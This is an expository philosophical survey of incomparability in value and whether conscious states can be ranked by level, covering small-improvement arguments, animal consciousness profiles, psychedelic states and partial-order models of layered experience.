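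The second argument starts from Strong Monotonicity, the principle that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. Suppose a law career is incomparable both with a clarinet career and with the same clarinet career plus ten dollars. Then, whatever the clarinet career's salary, there should be some law career that is incomparable with it both before and after a ten-dollar raise. If the salary keeps rising by ten dollars, at some point a raise turns a clarinet career that isn't good into one that is. Consider the law career that is supposed to be incomparable with both of these. If it is good, it is better than the lower-paid clarinet career. If it isn't, the higher-paid clarinet career is better than it. Either way, it is comparable with one of them.

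A defender of gaps could avoid this result by saying that gaps never cross the line between good and not good. But similar reasoning applies to "very good", "extremely good" and "one of the best", so each of these would also need a line that no gap crosses. Dorr and colleagues argue that this would soon leave little room for gaps.

The other option is to reject Strong Monotonicity. *In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg, 2025) defends the possibility of incomparable values against the arguments that rely on this principle. A simple model shows how the principle could fail. Careers are rated on meaning and pay and ranked by dominance, and a career counts as good if it gets at least 5 on both. A career rated (5, 5) is good and one rated (9, 4) is not, yet neither dominates the other. The model still satisfies a weaker principle, which both sides can accept, that anything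 at least as good as a good career is good.

This shows that someone can consistently accept the weaker principle and reject the stronger one. But it doesn't explain why "any healthy person is healthier than anyone who isn't healthy" sounds so obvious. Dorr and colleagues think their opponents should explain why ordinary speakers would make this mistake so regularly.

In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl use Comparability to argue that everyone has complete preferences and that there is almost always a single thing a person ought to do. They acknowledge that readers who find these conclusions unbelievable may take them as a reason to reject Comparability.

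Even if the principle is true, it is of limited use in designing a score. It implies that one career is at least as good as the other, but when the case is vague it cannot be used to work out which. It is also a claim about the logic of ordinary words, and Dorr and colleagues grant that technical relations with gaps may be worth studying. The next section discusses the separate question of whether "more conscious" is an ordinary comparative of the right kind.

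### How several dimensions produce one comparison

Adjectives like "clever" and "healthy" are multidimensional, meaning that how far they apply depends on several features. In a 1975 example from the linguist and philosopher Hans Kamp, Smith is less quick-witted than Jones but much better at solving mathematical problems. Both abilities count towards cleverness, and we have no rule for weighing them against each other.

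In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz start from Strong Pareto, the principle that a thing is better overall if it is better on one dimension and at least as good on all the others. This is the dominance principle applied to value, and it supports the second premise of the small-improvement argument, because the two clarinet careers differ only in pay. They also defend Dimensionalism, the hypothesis that how things compare overall depends only on how they compare on the dimensions. If they are right, no further ingredient of a good career could break a deadlock between meaning and pay.

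Suppose that comparing two careers depended only on which is more meaningful and which pays more, and not on the size of either gap. Every pair in which one career is more meaningful and the other pays more would then get the same verdict. The verdict couldn't be that they are equal. If it were, a clarinet career would be equal to each of two less meaningful law careers that both pay more than it does, even if one law career were better than the other because it was just as meaningful and paid more. So either the more meaningful career is better in every such pair, or the better-paid one is, or every such pair is incomparable.

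If neither pay nor meaning always takes priority, a total ordering of careers therefore has to use the sizes of the gaps in each and a rate at which pay makes up for meaning. The purpose of the comparison may set that rate. Chang stresses that a comparison is always made in some respect, and two careers that are hard to rank overall may be easy to rank as ways of paying off a debt. The rate is much more open when careers are compared only as "good careers", without saying what they should be good for.

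Even a comparison on a single dimension may have no definite answer. Broome compares a reddish-purple patch with a reddish-orange one. It may be indeterminate which is redder, although redness presumably does not combine several factors.

### Degrees of commensurability

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) propose in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* that commensurability (comparability in the sense used above) comes in degrees. They suggest that Einstein and Bach can't be ranked by genius, that Einstein is easier to favour over Chopin and easier still over Schumann, and that he was simply a greater genius than Salieri.

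On this account, a preference ordering is permissible unless a person ought not to have it. One thing is better than another if every permissible ordering ranks it higher, and the two are equal if every permissible ordering ranks them equally. When permissible orderings disagree, the two things are incommensurable, but the first is "almost better" if nearly all of the orderings favour it.

In the careers example, suppose the clarinet career has ratings of 8 for meaning and 3 for pay, the law career has 3 and 8, and any weight on meaning between 0.4 and 0.8 is permissible. With weighted sums, the clarinet career ranks higher whenever the weight is above 0.5, which is 75% of the permissible range. Raising its pay rating to 3.1 increases this to about 76%, and raising it to 4.5 increases it to about 97%. At 5, the clarinet career ranks higher at every permissible weight, so it is better. Small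 improvements count in this model, but a single one is rarely enough to put a career ahead in every permissible ordering.

The percentages depend on how we count. Hájek and Rabinowicz's simplest measure is the share of permissible orderings, not of weights. Leaving ties aside, the two original careers have two permissible orderings, and the clarinet career comes first in one of them. If we add the version of the clarinet career with a pay rating of 3.1, there are three orderings, because a few weights put the law career between the two clarinet careers. The original clarinet career ranks above the law career in only one of the three, so its degree falls from a half to a third although neither career has changed.

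"Almost better" can also form a cycle. Hájek and Rabinowicz give three permissible orderings of four options, listed here from best to worst: 3, 2, 1, 4; 2, 1, 4, 3; and 1, 4, 3, 2. Option 2 beats option 1 in two of the three orderings, as 3 does 2 and 4 does 3, yet option 1 beats option 4 in all of them. If two thirds seems too low for "almost", a longer list of options can raise the share as close to 100% as we like. Hájek and Rabinowicz use this to explain how a series of populations could seem to improve at every step and still end with one that is worse than the first. Because of the cycle, no single score can represent "almost better", just as none can represent the strength of the three dice.

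Dorr and colleagues object to the definition of "better" that this relies on. Suppose some permissible orderings rank one career above another and the rest rank the two equally. The first career is then at least as good as the second in every ordering, but the second is not at least as good as the first in every ordering. In ordinary usage that makes the first career better, but under this definition it is not, because not every ordering ranks it higher.

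### What could count as evidence

The obvious way to test for ignorance is to give people more information. If they came to agree as they learned more about the two careers, ignorance would probably explain their earlier hesitation. Andersson and Herlitz doubt that studying the options or asking experts would help in the standard cases. But people who knew everything about both careers might still not know how much pay should count against meaning.

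A bigger improvement tests whether the careers were only loosely equal. If adding ten thousand dollars instead of ten still doesn't make the clarinet career seem better, we are less likely to have been just ignoring small differences. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* considers arguments of this kind, which seem more promising than the original argument.

A list of which pairs people can and can't rank doesn't show whether the correct weight is unknown, vague or nonexistent. Suppose people can rank (8, 3) above (7, 2) and (3, 8) above (2, 7), but can't rank any other pair of these four profiles. This pattern rules out one kind of ignorance, in which each item has a place on a single scale and a separate margin of error. But ignorance of the weight could produce the same pattern, because those two rankings hold at any weight, while the order of every other pair depends on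 it. A vague weight or the absence of any correct weight would also produce this pattern.

Chang argues from how people react to hard comparisons that the problem isn't vagueness. We can settle whether a borderline man counts as bald by picking an answer, and no further question seems to remain. Someone torn between two careers still wants to know which answer is right. Dorr and colleagues reply that "good career" is undeniably vague, and that disagreement over whether a borderline career is good seems no less substantive than disagreement over which of two careers is better. If so, wanting a right answer is weak evidence against vagueness.

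In *Incommensurability and moral value*, Reiff (2013) doubts that examples can settle whether moral values are incommensurable. He treats incommensurability as a presupposition of morality as we know it, which people have to accept or reject before they adopt a moral theory.

Comparisons made for a definite purpose are easier to test. If one typist is faster and another more accurate, neither may seem better. But if an employer cares only about how long a finished page takes, and each error takes ten seconds to correct, then one extra error cancels out a ten-second lead in typing the page, which anyone can check with a stopwatch.

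## Whether one conscious state can be higher than another

Doctors often speak of levels of consciousness, usually on a scale from deep coma at the bottom to alert wakefulness at the top. In between are conditions such as the minimally conscious state, in which patients show slight and inconsistent signs of awareness. Some researchers add a second scale for the content of experience. Páleník (2024), in *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?*, describes a questionnaire of this kind, the Ictal Consciousness Inventory, which asks people with epilepsy about their seizures and scores level and content separately. The content questions include hallucinations, déjà vu, dream-like feelings and the sense that someone else is present. The answers tend to rise and fall together, as height and foot size do, but Páleník points out that this is not enough to make them amounts of one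 thing.

In *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016), the philosophers Tim Bayne and Jakob Hohwy and the neuroscientist Adrian Owen argued against the idea of levels altogether. Much of the later debate has been about their two objections.

One objection is that being conscious is not a matter of degree. A conscious creature has a subjective point of view, and any creature either has one or doesn't. Someone who takes off a blindfold becomes conscious of more things but does not gain more of a point of view. Similarly, Fortier-Davy and Millière note in *The multi-dimensional approach to drug-induced states* that one dog can be furrier and faster than another without being more of a dog.

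The other objection is that some pairs of global states, such as dreaming sleep and light sedation, have no determinate order. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen suggest that global states differ in which contents can become conscious (a sedated person, for instance, may have only fragmentary perceptions) and in what the person can do with those contents, such as report them or act on them. They drew radar charts to show what the profiles of several global states might look like. A radar chart has a spoke for each dimension and a line joining the values on neighbouring spokes, so if one state dominates another, its outline encloses the other's. The values in these charts are illustrative rather than measured.

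The same difficulty arises on McKilliam's account, in which a global state is a set of available capacities. *Modelling developments in consciousness within a multidimensional framework* gives the capacity for visual experiences of colour as an example. We could rank one state above another when it includes all of the other's capacities and more, but this wouldn't rank every pair of states. A dreamer can see vivid scenes but can't hear the anaesthetist, while a sedated patient may be able to hear the anaesthetist but not see vivid scenes, so neither set includes the other. Counting capacities would give a ranking, but it would depend on whether we count colour vision as one capacity or several.

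Whether one state is higher than another also depends on what we compare. Fortier-Davy and Millière distinguish a person's total experience at a given time from their way of being conscious, which depends on what they are able to experience and do. An alert person facing a blank wall in a silent room has a rather dull total experience but keeps all the abilities of someone awake. A dream could easily be a richer experience, even though the dreamer can do much less. The dreamer may therefore rank higher on total experience but lower on way of being conscious, even if both comparisons are complete.

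### Psychedelic states

People sometimes describe the effects of LSD and magic mushrooms as a higher state of consciousness. Bayne and Carter (2018), in *Dimensions of consciousness and the psychedelic state*, checked this claim against laboratory studies of LSD and of psilocybin, the psychedelic in the mushrooms. They gave priority to the effects that appear most reliably in questionnaires and perceptual tests. Some aspects of consciousness improve. For example, perception becomes richer and colours seem more vibrant. But attention and critical thinking suffer, and Farrow (2018), in *Altered consciousness isn’t higher consciousness*, mentions that people on these drugs are less able to understand proverbs. Bayne and Carter conclude that the psychedelic state is not higher than ordinary wakefulness, and that this mix of gains and losses is evidence against a single scale.

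Someone who believes in levels could reply that the gains and losses partly cancel out, which leaves the psychedelic state somewhere near wakefulness. Farrow raises this reply and answers that some of the changes don't seem to be gains or losses. People on psychedelics may feel at one with the world, or feel that time has changed, and neither seems clearly higher or lower. To apply dominance, we need to know which direction on each dimension counts as up. Fortier-Davy and Millière similarly write that "enhancement" and "impairment" generally make sense relative to some baseline performance on a task. Some tasks test memory and attention, but it is unclear what task would test the sense of self.

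Psychedelic states can still rank above wakefulness on a single measure of brain activity. Schartner, Carhart-Harris, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity*, found that brain signals were more diverse under ketamine, LSD and psilocybin than in wakeful rest. This is compatible with Bayne and Carter's findings, because signals can become more diverse while attention gets worse.

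Psychedelics may produce different states at different doses, which would have to be ranked separately. Fortier-Davy and Millière describe how the world first feels strange as the dose of LSD rises, then objects seem to change shape, and finally people see things that aren't there. But one person who had taken a very large dose reported being barely able to see anything, so perception doesn't always keep getting richer. Low doses of LSD and psilocybin can make people think about themselves more often, while medium and high doses can temporarily stop such thoughts. If a very high dose impoverishes both perception and thinking, the resulting state could be lower than ordinary wakefulness, even though milder psychedelic states can't be ranked against ordinary wakefulness.

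Fortier-Davy and Millière like the multidimensional approach but see a problem with Bayne and Carter's argument, which assumes that a psychedelic state would be higher if it scored higher on every dimension. That only makes sense if the dimensions are meaningfully related. If Alice is richer and taller than Bob and has higher blood pressure, there is still no overall quantity that she has more of. If the dimensions of consciousness are like this, a psychedelic state could score higher on all of them without being higher overall. If they are meaningfully related, it should be possible to combine them into an overall score, and then consciousness would come in degrees after all.

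In the earlier example of the boxes, length, width and height are all dimensions of size, so a box that is bigger on all three is bigger, unlike Alice, who is not more of anything. But if "bigger" means that one box can hold the other, extra width can't make up for a box being too short. So dimensions can belong to one property even if there is no rate at which we can trade them off. Fortier-Davy and Millière use well-being as an example of combining dimensions. If Alice is much happier than Bob and in much better mental health, but has slightly less sense of meaning in life, it is reasonable to say that she is better off overall. As with the two flats, we can rank this pair although neither dominates, but a total ordering would have to rank every pair.

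### Profiles of animal consciousness

Animals differ from each other more than a person's waking and dreaming states do. Birch and colleagues use five dimensions to describe these differences. Perceptual richness is how much detail an animal consciously perceives, and evaluative richness is how finely its good and bad feelings respond to its circumstances. Unity is how far its experiences at one moment belong to a single perspective, and temporality is how far they are connected over time. Selfhood is the animal's awareness of itself as distinct from the rest of the world.

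They sketch profiles for elephants, corvids (the family of crows and jays) and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses), though they stress that these are conjectures. Most mammals have a thick bundle of nerve fibres, the corpus callosum, that connects the two halves of the brain. Birds have nothing like it, so their experience may be less unified. But there is strong evidence that corvids can think about the past and the future. California scrub-jays plan ahead when they decide where to store food, and ravens offered a choice of objects take tools they will need later. An elephant might therefore be higher than a scrub-jay on unity but lower on temporality.

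Even within one of these dimensions, such as unity, an animal may rank high in one respect and low in another. If a pigeon learns to respond to something it sees with one eye, it can often respond when only the other eye sees it. This happens in the lower frontal part of the visual field, which guides pecking, but in nearly all pigeons it does not seem to happen in the upper and side parts. It is hard to say how unified a pigeon's vision is overall, and harder to compare it with the vision of an animal that has a different pattern of connections. Birch and colleagues chose only five dimensions for practical reasons, since no number would capture every interesting difference.

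Dung and Newen (2023), in *Profiles of animal consciousness*, extend the list to ten dimensions. They add the intensity of good and bad feelings, the experience of controlling one's actions, the experience of one's body as one's own and three kinds of mental processing. They also separate the unity of the world as an animal experiences it from the unity of the animal's experience of itself. Each dimension gets a score from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong), based on experts' judgment of the published evidence rather than a formula. Their test cases are primates and rodents. The comparison has twelve rows because they score both kinds of unity twice, for a single moment and over time.

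| Dimension | Primates | Rodents |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | 3 | 3 |
| Evaluative richness | 3 | 3 |
| Intensity of feelings | 0 | 0 |
| Unity of the world at a moment | 3 | 2 |
| Unity of the world over time | 3 | 2 |
| Unity of the self at a moment | 3 | 0 |
| Unity of the self over time | 3 | 2 |
| Experience of agency | 3 | 2 |
| Experience of body ownership | 2 | 2 |
| Reasoning | 3 | 2 |
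| Learning | 3 | 2 |
| Abstraction | 3 | 3 |

Primates are higher in seven rows and rodents in none, so primates dominate on these scores. Dung and Newen reject a single hierarchy, but they say that if this result survives further research, primates have, in a meaningful sense, a "higher level" of consciousness than rodents. A multidimensional approach can therefore still support a claim that one group is higher than another.

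There is good reason to doubt this result, however, because a score of 0 can mean that nobody has found evidence. Both groups get 0 for the intensity of feelings because researchers have no good way to compare intensity across species, though intensity probably matters most for how badly pain hurts an animal. Rodents get 0 for unity of the self at a moment because they have not passed the test of recognising a mark on their own body in a mirror, and Dung and Newen know of no particular evidence that they are aware of their bodies. Dung and Newen say that scores will tend to increase as researchers learn more, so some of the gaps in the table may reflect how much research people have done.

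The scores can also hide differences in the opposite direction. One piece of evidence about the unity of the world over time is how fast a light must flicker before it looks steady. The threshold is about 60 flashes per second for humans, 39 for brown rats and 120 for golden-mantled ground squirrels. The squirrels exceed humans on this component, but rodents as a group score 2 and primates 3. The ranking also depends on which dimensions are chosen. Dung and Newen took human consciousness as their starting point, and they acknowledge that dogs would probably score higher than humans on smell if each sense had its own dimension. That one extra dimension would stop humans from dominating dogs, whatever their scores on the others.

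### Degrees without a total ordering

Lee (2023), in *Degrees of Consciousness*, argues that both of the 2016 objections fail. Lee replies to the first by distinguishing whether something is conscious from how conscious it is. A car is either moving or not, but some moving cars are faster than others. In the same way, every conscious creature could definitely have a point of view while some were more conscious than others. Dung and Newen similarly distinguish which animals are conscious from what their consciousness is like.

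This reply shows only that consciousness could come in degrees. Cars can differ in speed, but there doesn't seem to be anything a dog can have more of that would make it more of a dog. Someone who thinks consciousness does come in degrees still has to say what varies in consciousness as speed varies in cars.

A more radical reply is that having a point of view is not all-or-nothing. Schwitzgebel (2023) argues in *Borderline consciousness* that in some cases it is neither determinately true nor determinately false that there is something it is like to be a creature. Lee's reply doesn't depend on this, because the boundary between conscious and unconscious could be sharp even if consciousness came in degrees above it, just as there is a sharp boundary between having no money and having some.

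Lee replies to the ordering objection that a property can come in degrees even if some pairs of things can't be ranked by it. Size, for example, comes in degrees. An apple and a banana are both bigger than a blueberry, but it may not be clear which of the two is bigger, because the banana is longer and the apple is thicker. Similarly, even if neither dreaming nor light sedation is higher than the other, other pairs of states could still be ranked.

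An experiment that Dung and Newen discuss gives a plausible example of two conscious states, one higher than the other. Researchers anaesthetised macaques and then stimulated an area deep in the brain, the central lateral thalamus. Dung and Newen interpret the result as a basic form of awareness, in which the monkeys reacted to what they perceived but were not alert enough for the more complex tasks they could do when normally awake. Unless the stimulated monkeys had some ability or richness of experience that they lack when normally awake, normal wakefulness was the higher state.

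### Looking for something like volume

The fruit example may help the other side more than it seems to, because all three fruits can be ranked by volume. If we lowered each into a full jug, the blueberry would spill the least water, and the apple and the banana would spill either different amounts or the same amount. If consciousness had something like volume, the dreamer and the sedated patient would also have a definite order, even though the dreamer sees more and the patient can respond more.

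Páleník, following Lee, distinguishes the number of dimensions needed to describe a thing from the number along which one of its properties varies. A cube has three dimensions, but its volume is a single quantity, and having six faces is not a matter of degree. Conscious states may likewise need many dimensions to describe them, but that doesn't settle whether being conscious varies in several ways like shape, varies along one scale like volume, or doesn't come in degrees, like having six faces.

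We can measure a solid's volume by cutting it into small cubes of equal size and counting them. This works for a solid of any shape, and nobody has to decide how much length is worth how much thickness. To measure the volume of a conscious state in the same way, we would need units that we could count in a dream as well as in a sedated patient, and a reason to treat a unit of sound as equal to a unit of colour. Integrated information theory, which a later section covers, identifies the amount of consciousness with a single quantity calculated from a system's causal structure. Most other proposals have no agreed unit of this kind.

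Páleník describes three possible outcomes, depending on how many ways of combining the dimensions are acceptable. If only one is correct, any two states have an order. If several are acceptable, only some pairs have the same order under all of them, and the order of the rest is vague. If none is acceptable, the states have no overall order, although we may still rank them on each dimension. We can't tell which of these is true from the number of dimensions.

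The number of dimensions does matter if there is no acceptable way to trade them off and we have to rely on dominance. Lee considers the possibility that consciousness has a very large number of dimensions, in which case almost no two creatures could be compared. If the dimensions vary independently and there are no ties, the chance that one of two randomly picked creatures is higher on all *n* dimensions is 1 in 2^(*n*−1). That is 1 in 16 with five dimensions, 1 in 512 with ten, and less than one in 500 million with thirty. Consciousness would still come in degrees on Lee's account if so few pairs could be ranked, but the phrase "more conscious" would be nearly useless.

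This problem is less serious if the dimensions tend to rise together. Birch and colleagues suggest that an animal that is good at connecting its experiences over time may also be more aware of itself. In Dung and Newen's comparison, primates scored at least as high as rodents in every row, which would be surprising if the rows were independent. The dimensions could be correlated, or the pattern could result from starting with human abilities and giving 0 where evidence is missing. More comparisons between distantly related animals, such as octopuses and crows, would help to tell which explanation is right.

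Having many dimensions also doesn't prevent a ranking if the dimensions share a unit. A jar of a thousand coins might take a thousand numbers to describe, one for the value of each coin, but it still has one total value. We can add up the coins because a shop will accept two fifty-cent coins in place of a euro. Adding up the parts of an experience is correct only if something similar is true of them.

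### What would count as degrees of consciousness

A property can come in degrees and vary between conscious states without its degrees being degrees of consciousness. Pulse rate, for instance, is usually higher in a frightened person than in someone under anaesthesia. Lee therefore uses criteria of threshold, difference and similarity to analyse what a property must be like for its degrees to count as degrees of consciousness.

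The threshold is zero, so a creature is conscious if it has any of the property and unconscious if it has none. Pulse fails this test because people in a coma have a pulse. Roughly, a property does poorly on the difference and similarity criteria if it can change while experience stays the same, or if two almost identical experiences can have very different amounts of it. Pulse does badly here too, because it can rise slightly without changing what a person experiences.

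The criteria also cast doubt on the last three rows of the table. Reasoning, learning and abstraction are ways of processing information, and Dung and Newen say that the processing need not itself be conscious. One animal could therefore reason better than another even if their experiences were the same. Its higher score would be evidence about its consciousness but would not mean that it was conscious to a higher degree.

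Lee concludes that most theories of consciousness imply that it comes in degrees, though the answer depends on which theory is true. On one kind of theory, a creature's total experience consists of elementary experiences, such as seeing a patch of red in one place or hearing a single tone. The number of these is a good candidate for the creature's degree of consciousness, because a creature with none is unconscious, one is enough for consciousness, and adding another changes what the creature experiences. This theory therefore gives a total ordering. A dreamer with 900 elementary experiences would be more conscious than a sedated patient with 600, even if the patient could answer questions and the dreamer couldn't.

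Now suppose that a creature can also be more or less aware of each elementary experience. The dreamer has more experiences but is aware of each only to degree 0.3, while the patient is aware of each to degree 0.6. The number of experiences and the awareness of each both look like degrees of consciousness, but they rank the dreamer and the patient in opposite orders. Each gives a total ordering by itself, and the problem is that we have no reason to prefer one ordering over the other.

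We could multiply the number of experiences by the degree of awareness, which gives 270 for the dreamer and 360 for the patient. The patient would then be more conscious overall. But this assumes that one experience at degree 0.6 counts for as much as two at degree 0.3. The degrees would have to be on a ratio scale, and even then we would still need a reason to compare the products. If the degrees only indicated order, we could replace 0.3 with 0.5 and keep 0.6, and the dreamer would rank higher, by 450 to 360.

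The ordering objection can therefore fail to refute degrees of consciousness and still be a serious problem for a single scale. Lee's argument for degrees requires only that some pairs of creatures or states can be ordered. An exact score requires that every pair can be ordered, and that the order comes from the nature of consciousness rather than from a choice to rank by number or by awareness. A theory that provides only one quantity to rank by would meet this requirement. But the scale would then depend on that theory, so showing that consciousness comes in degrees would not be enough to justify it.

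### Whether "more conscious" makes sense

Some philosophers think the debate is confused because "conscious", in the phenomenal sense, does not allow comparisons. Adjectives like "tall" are gradable, so we can say "taller" or "slightly tall". "Prime" is not gradable, since 7 is no more prime than 5. Many comparisons using "something it is like", the standard phrase for phenomenal consciousness, do sound wrong. For example, it is odd to say that there is more something it is like to be a human than to be a bat.

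In *The Gradability of 'Conscious'* (January 2026), Lee and Mankowitz argue that "conscious" is sometimes gradable. They classify it, in these uses, as a minimal-standard adjective, like "wet". A towel with any water on it is wet, and one with more water can be wetter. "Tall" works differently, because having some height isn't enough to make a person tall. If "conscious" works like "wet", the slightest experience makes a creature conscious, but another creature could still be more conscious. The classification therefore fits Lee's reply to the first objection.

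Lee and Mankowitz accept that both sides have something to explain. Some competent speakers ask which of two animals is more conscious, while others say the question makes no sense, so one group must be confused about a word it uses well in other contexts. Lee and Mankowitz think the sceptics are wrong, and they propose an explanation for the mistake. But people compared how hot things were long before they knew what heat was. Likewise, even if Lee and Mankowitz are right about the word "conscious", we can't learn from how people use it whether humans are more conscious than octopuses.

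If "more conscious" is an ordinary comparative, the principle of Comparability from the previous section applies to it, so either the human is at least as conscious as the octopus or the octopus is at least as conscious as the human. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl would say the same about the sizes of the apple and the banana. On their view, Lee's fruit example shows that "bigger" is vague, not that size is only partially ordered.

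However, comparability only applies while a word keeps a single meaning, and "more conscious" may have several. A nurse who says a patient is more conscious than yesterday probably means the patient is more responsive. By that standard, the lightly sedated patient is clearly more conscious than the dreamer, who can't hear the telephone. Someone who wakes from an overwhelming dream and says they have never felt so conscious is probably describing how vivid it was, and by that standard the dreamer may be more conscious.

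## Mathematical models in which experiences are only partly ordered

Bayne, Hohwy and Owen rejected levels of consciousness partly because some pairs of states seem impossible to rank. Tsuchiya and Saigo (2021), in *A relational approach to consciousness*, want to keep levels but drop the assumption that any two can be ranked. They think the critics assumed that levels must be ordered like numbers.

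### Levels as a preorder

Tsuchiya and Saigo use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes things by the arrows between them. In their model of levels, the arrows connect global states such as coma and full wakefulness. An arrow from state A to state B means that A's level of consciousness is higher than or equal to B's. Every state has an arrow to itself, since its level equals itself, and the arrows are transitive. These two properties make the relation a preorder.

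In a preorder, state A is higher than state B if an arrow runs only from A to B. The two are at the same level if arrows run both ways, and unranked if no arrow runs between them. A preorder is therefore what earlier sections called a partial ordering. Mathematicians usually use "partial order" only for a preorder in which no two different items tie.

Tsuchiya and Saigo draw arrows from full wakefulness to dreamless sleep, deep anaesthesia and coma, but they doubt that anyone can rank vivid dreaming against drowsy wakefulness, or coma against deep general anaesthesia. They draw no arrow between low-level states if people in them can't compare their own levels and show no behaviour that would allow a meaningful comparison. They also suggest drawing arrows only within a species. An awake dog would rank above an anaesthetised dog, but no state of a dog would rank above or below any state of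 a cat.

These are good reasons for not drawing an arrow, but they don't show that the states have no order. If consciousness disappears in both coma and deep anaesthesia, as Tsuchiya and Saigo suppose, it is natural to conclude that both are at zero, so arrows should run both ways between them. Nobody in a coma can confirm this, but the dead can't compare their levels either, and Tsuchiya and Saigo report without objection the usual view that the dead are at zero.

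The model's lack of arrows between species is even harder to accept as a claim about consciousness. If a deeply anaesthetised mouse experiences nothing, a wide-awake human is surely at a higher level. So a missing arrow may mean that two states are incomparable, or only that nobody has found a way to compare them. Tsuchiya and Saigo call their model a toy example, and researchers could add arrows as they learn more.

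In this model, a consciousness meter would have to assign a whole number to each state and never give the higher of two states the lower number. One meter might read 10 under deep anaesthesia and 100 in wakefulness, while another reads 20 and 200, and both would be valid. A meter could also give coma a 1 and deep anaesthesia a 2 even if no arrow connects them.

This is almost a one-way score, but a meter that always reads 50 would also pass the test because it never gives a higher state a lower number.

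### Building an order from layers of experience

In the preorder, somebody has to decide where the arrows go. In 2025 Tsuchiya, Joaquín Díaz-Boils and Camilo Signorelli published a model that derives the order from the parts of an experience, called layers, which the researcher chooses. The model represents each layer, a minimal experience such as hearing a melody, as a network of dots joined by coloured lines. Each colour stands for an aspect of experience, such as hearing or taste.

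Layers can combine in two ways. In G ⊗ H, they are side by side, either experienced separately or only available to be combined. In G ⊙ H, they merge and are experienced together. An earlier model, in *Multilayer networks as embodied consciousness interactions*, used the same merging operation for the brain and body. Merging is done first, so G ⊗ H ⊙ K means G ⊗ (H ⊙ K). The order of the layers matters for ⊗ but not for ⊙. In G ⊗ H ⊗ K, G can interact with H before K.

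One combination of layers ranks at or below another combination of the same layers if changing zero or more ⊗ signs to ⊙ turns the first into the second. For example, let G be a melody, H the taste of chocolate and K the sight of a landscape. G ⊗ H ⊗ K, in which all three are separate, ranks below G ⊙ H ⊗ K, in which the melody and the chocolate have merged. That ranks below G ⊙ H ⊙ K, in which all three have merged.

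This is a partial order. Every combination ranks at or below itself, because changing no signs is allowed. If some changes lead from *x* to *y*, and further changes lead from *y* to *z*, then together they lead from *x* to *z*. Two different combinations can't each rank at or below the other, because every change adds a ⊙ and none removes one, so changes can never lead back to the combination they started from.

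G ⊙ H ⊗ K puts the melody and the chocolate together and keeps the landscape separate, while G ⊗ H ⊙ K puts the chocolate and the landscape together and keeps the melody separate. To get from the first to the second, we would have to separate the melody from the chocolate, and to get back, we would have to separate the chocolate from the landscape. The rule only lets us merge things, so neither combination ranks at or below the other. Each is ahead at one of the two symbols, as with two profiles of which neither dominates.

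The model can also compare species that have different numbers of layers, perhaps because one has senses that the other lacks. If the signs are otherwise the same, the combination with extra layers ranks higher. But the model doesn't rank G ⊙ H ⊗ K against G ⊗ H ⊗ K ⊗ L, because the first merges two layers and the second has more layers. Díaz-Boils, Tsuchiya and Signorelli conclude that a species that is higher on a supposed evolutionary scale does not always have a "bigger" consciousness.

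### What supports the rule

The three researchers describe it as counterintuitive that their ordering ranks only some experiences, but they acknowledge that the limits on comparison come from their modelling choices. Any rule that compares signs place by place will leave two combinations unranked if each has a ⊙ where the other has a ⊗. This result doesn't use measurements of anyone's experience. A different rule applied to the same layers, such as ranking by the number of ⊙ signs, would rank or tie every pair.

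Their reason for the rule is that merged experiences are more unified. They then ask how one arrangement of the same ingredients could be more unified than another. This is a fair reason not to rank G ⊙ H ⊗ K above G ⊗ H ⊙ K, but it is just as good a reason to call them equally unified.

The rule looks less plausible when we add a fourth layer, L, the smell of the sea. In G ⊙ H ⊙ K ⊗ L, the melody, the chocolate and the landscape are together and only the smell is separate. In G ⊗ H ⊗ K ⊙ L, only the landscape and the smell are together. Most people would probably call the first more unified, but the rule leaves the pair unranked.

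Much of the incomparability also comes from the order in which the model lists separate layers. Three layers give 13 combinations: six with everything separate, six with one merged pair and one with everything merged. The rule ranks only 24 of the 78 pairs of combinations. If we ignored the order, there would be five combinations, and the rule would rank seven of the ten pairs.

It is not obvious that the listing order should count. The model treats (G ⊙ H) ⊗ K and K ⊗ (G ⊙ H) as different and unranked, although both group the melody with the chocolate and keep the landscape separate. Listing order is supposed to represent which parts could interact first, but when only two groups are left, each can interact only with the other.

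### Counting the merged layers

Díaz-Boils, Tsuchiya and Signorelli define a level of conscious experience by the number of ⊙ signs. Among combinations of the same layers, moving up the order means changing at least one ⊗ to ⊙, so the higher combination always has the higher count. However, two combinations with different counts may not be ordered relative to each other.

However, the count is inexact because it ties or orders pairs that are unranked. For example, it ties G ⊙ H ⊗ K and G ⊗ H ⊙ K by giving each one point. It orders K ⊗ G ⊗ H, which gets 0, and G ⊙ H ⊗ K, which gets 1, even though no change of signs leads from one to the other. For three layers, the count ties 30 of the 54 unranked pairs and orders the other 24.

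With four layers, the model's own rule can leave two experiences at different levels unranked, even if we keep the listing order fixed. G ⊗ H ⊙ K ⊙ L gets 2 and G ⊙ H ⊗ K ⊗ L gets 1, but the rule doesn't rank them because each has a ⊙ where the other has a ⊗. The modellers write that levels are comparable and that contents at the same level are not, which is right about the counts but doesn't mean that the rule ranks every pair of experiences at different levels.

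The count also isn't a one-way score when the number of layers varies, because G ⊗ H ⊗ K ranks above G ⊗ H, yet both get 0. We could fix this by adding the number of layers to the count, which gives both G ⊙ H ⊗ K and G ⊗ H ⊗ K ⊗ L a score of 4. But if we count each ⊙ twice, the first scores higher, 5 to 4, and if we instead count each layer twice, the second scores higher, 8 to 7. The model provides no basis for choosing among these weights.

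### When an order belongs to experience

We could easily put a person's experiences in a total order by listing them alphabetically, with chocolate before landscape and landscape before melody, but that order would reflect only their names. Philosophers call a general version of this difficulty the Newman problem. Kleiner argues in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science* that it threatens theories of consciousness, but that it does not arise if we understand the structure of experience in the right way.

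Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?*, propose two conditions that would exclude the alphabetical list. First, the structure must relate aspects of experience, such as colours as a person sees them. Second, each relation in the structure must have a corresponding aspect of experience, which must change if a change in the experience breaks the relation and stay the same if it doesn't.

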